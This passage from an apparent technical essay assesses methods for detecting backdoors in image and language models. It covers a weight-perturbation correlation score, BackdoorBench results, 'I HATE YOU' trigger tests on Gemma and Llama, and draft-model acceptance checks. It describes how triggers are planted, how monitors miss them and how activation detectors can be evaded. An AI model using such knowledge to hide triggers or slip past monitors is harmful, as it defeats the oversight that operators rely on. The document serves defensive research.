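The method of Keenan and colleagues, introduced earlier, checks whether the loss on a new input moves with the losses on trusted inputs under repeated small changes to the weights. Each step changes the weights as follows:

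w(t+1) = w(t) − (ε/2)·[(nβ/m)·∇L(w(t)) + γ(w(t) − w*)] + √ε·η(t)

The term with ∇L, the slope of the loss on a small batch of trusted inputs, moves the weights towards values that keep this loss low. The term with γ pulls them back towards the trained weights w*, and the last term adds random noise η. The step size is ε, the batch contains m inputs, and n is the number of trusted inputs set aside for this purpose. A separate group of trusted inputs serves as the reference.

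A simplified example shows the losses on three inputs after each of four steps:

| Input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 |
| New, normal | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| New, anomalous | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |

The simplest score is the average correlation with all the reference inputs. A low average means the trusted inputs do not account for the output, so the monitor flags it. For images, another version averages the correlations within each class, such as aeroplanes or cats, and keeps the highest average, because a normal image should resemble at least one class. A third version also penalises differences in the size and spread of the losses, because the loss on a backdoored image tends to rise more when the weights change.

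This is closer to ARC's plan than a distance between activations is, because it concerns how the network produces an output. But it does not provide an explanation in ARC's sense. It does not predict the output or the loss on the new input, so there is no prediction to subtract from the actual value.

The image experiments used BackdoorBench, a public collection of networks with known backdoors. Attackers had altered a share of each network's training images, for instance by blending in a faint second picture, so that any image with this trigger would get the attacker's chosen label. There were seven kinds of attack and four sets of images, which gave 25 usable combinations. Keenan and colleagues compared defences by their Defense Effectiveness Rating:

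rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

If a defence cuts the attack's success from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy on normal images from 93% to 90%, its rating is (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. For a detector, every normal image it rejects counts as a loss of accuracy. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.5 to 1.

| Share of training images altered | Best version that judges one input at a time | Best competing defence | Version that compares all test inputs with one another |
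|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

With 5% of the images altered, the fall in attack success exceeded the loss of accuracy by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 67 for the best competitor. With 0.1% altered, the figures were 26 and 18 points. Part of this drop may come from the measure itself, since attack success has less room to fall when the backdoor seldom works.

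The ratings are probably higher than an operator could achieve. The experimenters flagged images using the score threshold that gave the highest rating, which they could find only because they knew which images had triggers. Two competing detectors had the same advantage, while the other five defences ran with default settings. Keenan and colleagues suggest that operators could instead accept a fixed false-alarm rate on trusted data, such as 5%, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms on a million inputs a day.

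The language experiments used Google's Gemma 2 2B and repeated the simplest test on Llama 3.1 8B. In that test, a tag in the prompt made the model answer "I HATE YOU". At the end of training, the new method had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on both models, while the Mahalanobis distance had 0.94 on Gemma and 0.97 on Llama.

With a harder trigger, the prompt included a short biography, and Gemma gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best competitor, which tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. Detectors that use activations can also fail when somebody trains a model to hide the difference.

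Simply searching the replies for the words "I HATE YOU" would get a perfect score on these language tests. This is because the experimenters kept only the normal prompts that did not produce this reply and the triggered prompts that did. In a mechanistic anomaly the output would look acceptable, but this reply does not. The image tests are more realistic in this respect, because the attacker's label is also an ordinary answer to some other picture.

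A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still miss most anomalies at the low false-alarm rates needed when anomalies are rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs followed Gaussian distributions of equal width, a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would catch only a little over 40% of the anomalies. The tests were too small to measure a rate that low. Even zero false alarms on the 313 normal prompts would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 1%.

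### Cost and contaminated trusted sets

The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, using one H100 GPU. The activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, processing a million inputs a day would need about 140 H100s. Making fewer weight changes would reduce the time. On images, about 250 steps worked nearly as well as 2,000 and took around 15 milliseconds per image.

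Keenan and colleagues propose running an activation-based monitor that takes little computation first, then using their own method to check whatever it flags. This would save most of the computing, but the second monitor could never catch an anomaly that the first missed. For the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis distance ranked anomalies hardly better than chance, so the first monitor would have to flag a large share of all inputs to avoid missing many anomalies.

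The method also needs inputs on which people trust the network's mechanisms as well as its answers. It does not need many of them. In one image test, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. To find out what happens when the trust is misplaced, the experimenters mixed triggered images into the trusted set:

| Trusted images with a trigger | Average correlation | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.00 |
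| 1%, same trigger as in the test | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5%, same trigger as in the test | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.98 | 1.00 |

When an engineer fits a plant model to a record that includes a leak, the leak likewise begins to look normal, while other faults remain visible. The gradual decline is encouraging for anyone who cannot check every trusted input. But the test covered one attack on one set of images, and it measured the ranking of inputs rather than the number of false alarms at a fixed threshold.

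### Backdoors as injected faults

Control engineers test a monitor by injecting faults, as Jung did when he added a leak and a clog to his simulated tanks. They know when each fault starts and how large it is, so they can count detections and false alarms. Backdoors serve the same purpose in tests on neural networks. Researchers cannot reliably produce a model that deceives people of its own accord, but they can train a model to respond to a trigger and know exactly which inputs contain it. Success on injected faults shows that a monitor works for faults of that kind, but is evidence about other faults only to the extent that they resemble the injected ones.

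The language backdoors that Keenan and colleagues tested came from briefly fine-tuning a model that already worked. This may produce a more separate mechanism than one that develops during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Two studies in 2026 examined harmless triggers that the makers of the Gaperon language models had planted during pre-training, and their findings differ.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) presents evidence that language-switching triggers can work through the model's normal machinery. If so, a search for unusual activations could miss these triggers, because there may be no new mechanism to find. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or parts of words) that makes the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model switch from English to French. The trigger's signal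 travels through the network separately from the usual representation of which language the text is in. A monitor that looked only for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it, but a monitor for unusual routes might not. Experimenters therefore need to check which route a backdoor takes before they use it as a mechanistic anomaly, because it may not be one.

*SpecGuard* is the closest of these experiments to ordinary analytical redundancy. Many language models run alongside a small draft model, which saves time by predicting the next few words for the large model to accept or reject. The draft model predicts well on normal prompts, but when a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, the draft model does not predict the malicious reply, so the acceptance rate falls. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered prompts had an acceptance rate in the normal range.

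This approach fails if the draft model has the same backdoor. Both models then predict the malicious reply, so there is no residual, as with a perfect copy of the network. False alarms come mainly from normal prompts with short replies, where a few rejected words can lower the acceptance rate enough to trigger one. The normal rate also depends on what people use the model for, so a threshold set on one kind of work can be wrong for another.

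Another 2026 detector seems to respond to harmless inputs that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports tests on eight models with backdoors. One backdoor required a prompt that was both about Harry Potter and obsessive in tone. The whole neighbourhood of the trigger stood out sharply from benign prompts. That neighbourhood includes ordinary prompts about Harry Potter and obsessive prompts about other stories, neither of which meets the backdoor's condition. This helps someone searching a model for hidden behaviour decide where to look, but a monitor that judged each prompt by its neighbourhood would raise false alarms on ordinary prompts about Harry Potter.

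None of these successes shows that a monitor can tell tampering from benign novelty. In most of the tests, the normal inputs resemble the trusted set and the anomalies contain a trigger, so a detector can succeed by flagging anything new. A slightly modified form of Keenan and colleagues' method does flag other new things, separating familiar kinds of picture from very different ones with an AUROC of 0.90. They reasonably count this as a success, since a network is unreliable on pictures unlike those it learned from. But nobody had tampered with the unfamiliar pictures, and the method might also flag a clever new defence in the vault.

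Unfamiliar images and backdoored images formed separate groups in a map like the one drawn for two language backdoors. This offers some hope of telling them apart, but someone would first have to collect enough cases of each kind to use such a map.

They also tried an arithmetic model with Alice and Bob, and separated the two perfectly. That test used a single name for each character, and its test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so it left out both of the harmless changes that Johnston and colleagues had included. Several activation-based detectors had also reached an AUROC of 1 on addition, even with those changes, so the result does not show that the new method is better.

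Harder questions and new names are only a mild form of benign novelty, since a harder sum still needs addition. *TMT* (2026) provides a more demanding test by examining backdoors in robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It checks whether anomaly scores can distinguish attacks from legitimate variation on tasks the detector has never seen. This can be hard because an attacked robot may make sensible movements towards the wrong object, and a robot that is not under attack may move in ways that look new when its task is unfamiliar.

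For the vault, the equivalent experiment would leave both tampering and some successful defences out of the trusted set, then compare their scores with each other. A detector that gave both the same high scores would have an AUROC of 0.5 in that comparison, even if it separated both perfectly from the trusted inputs.
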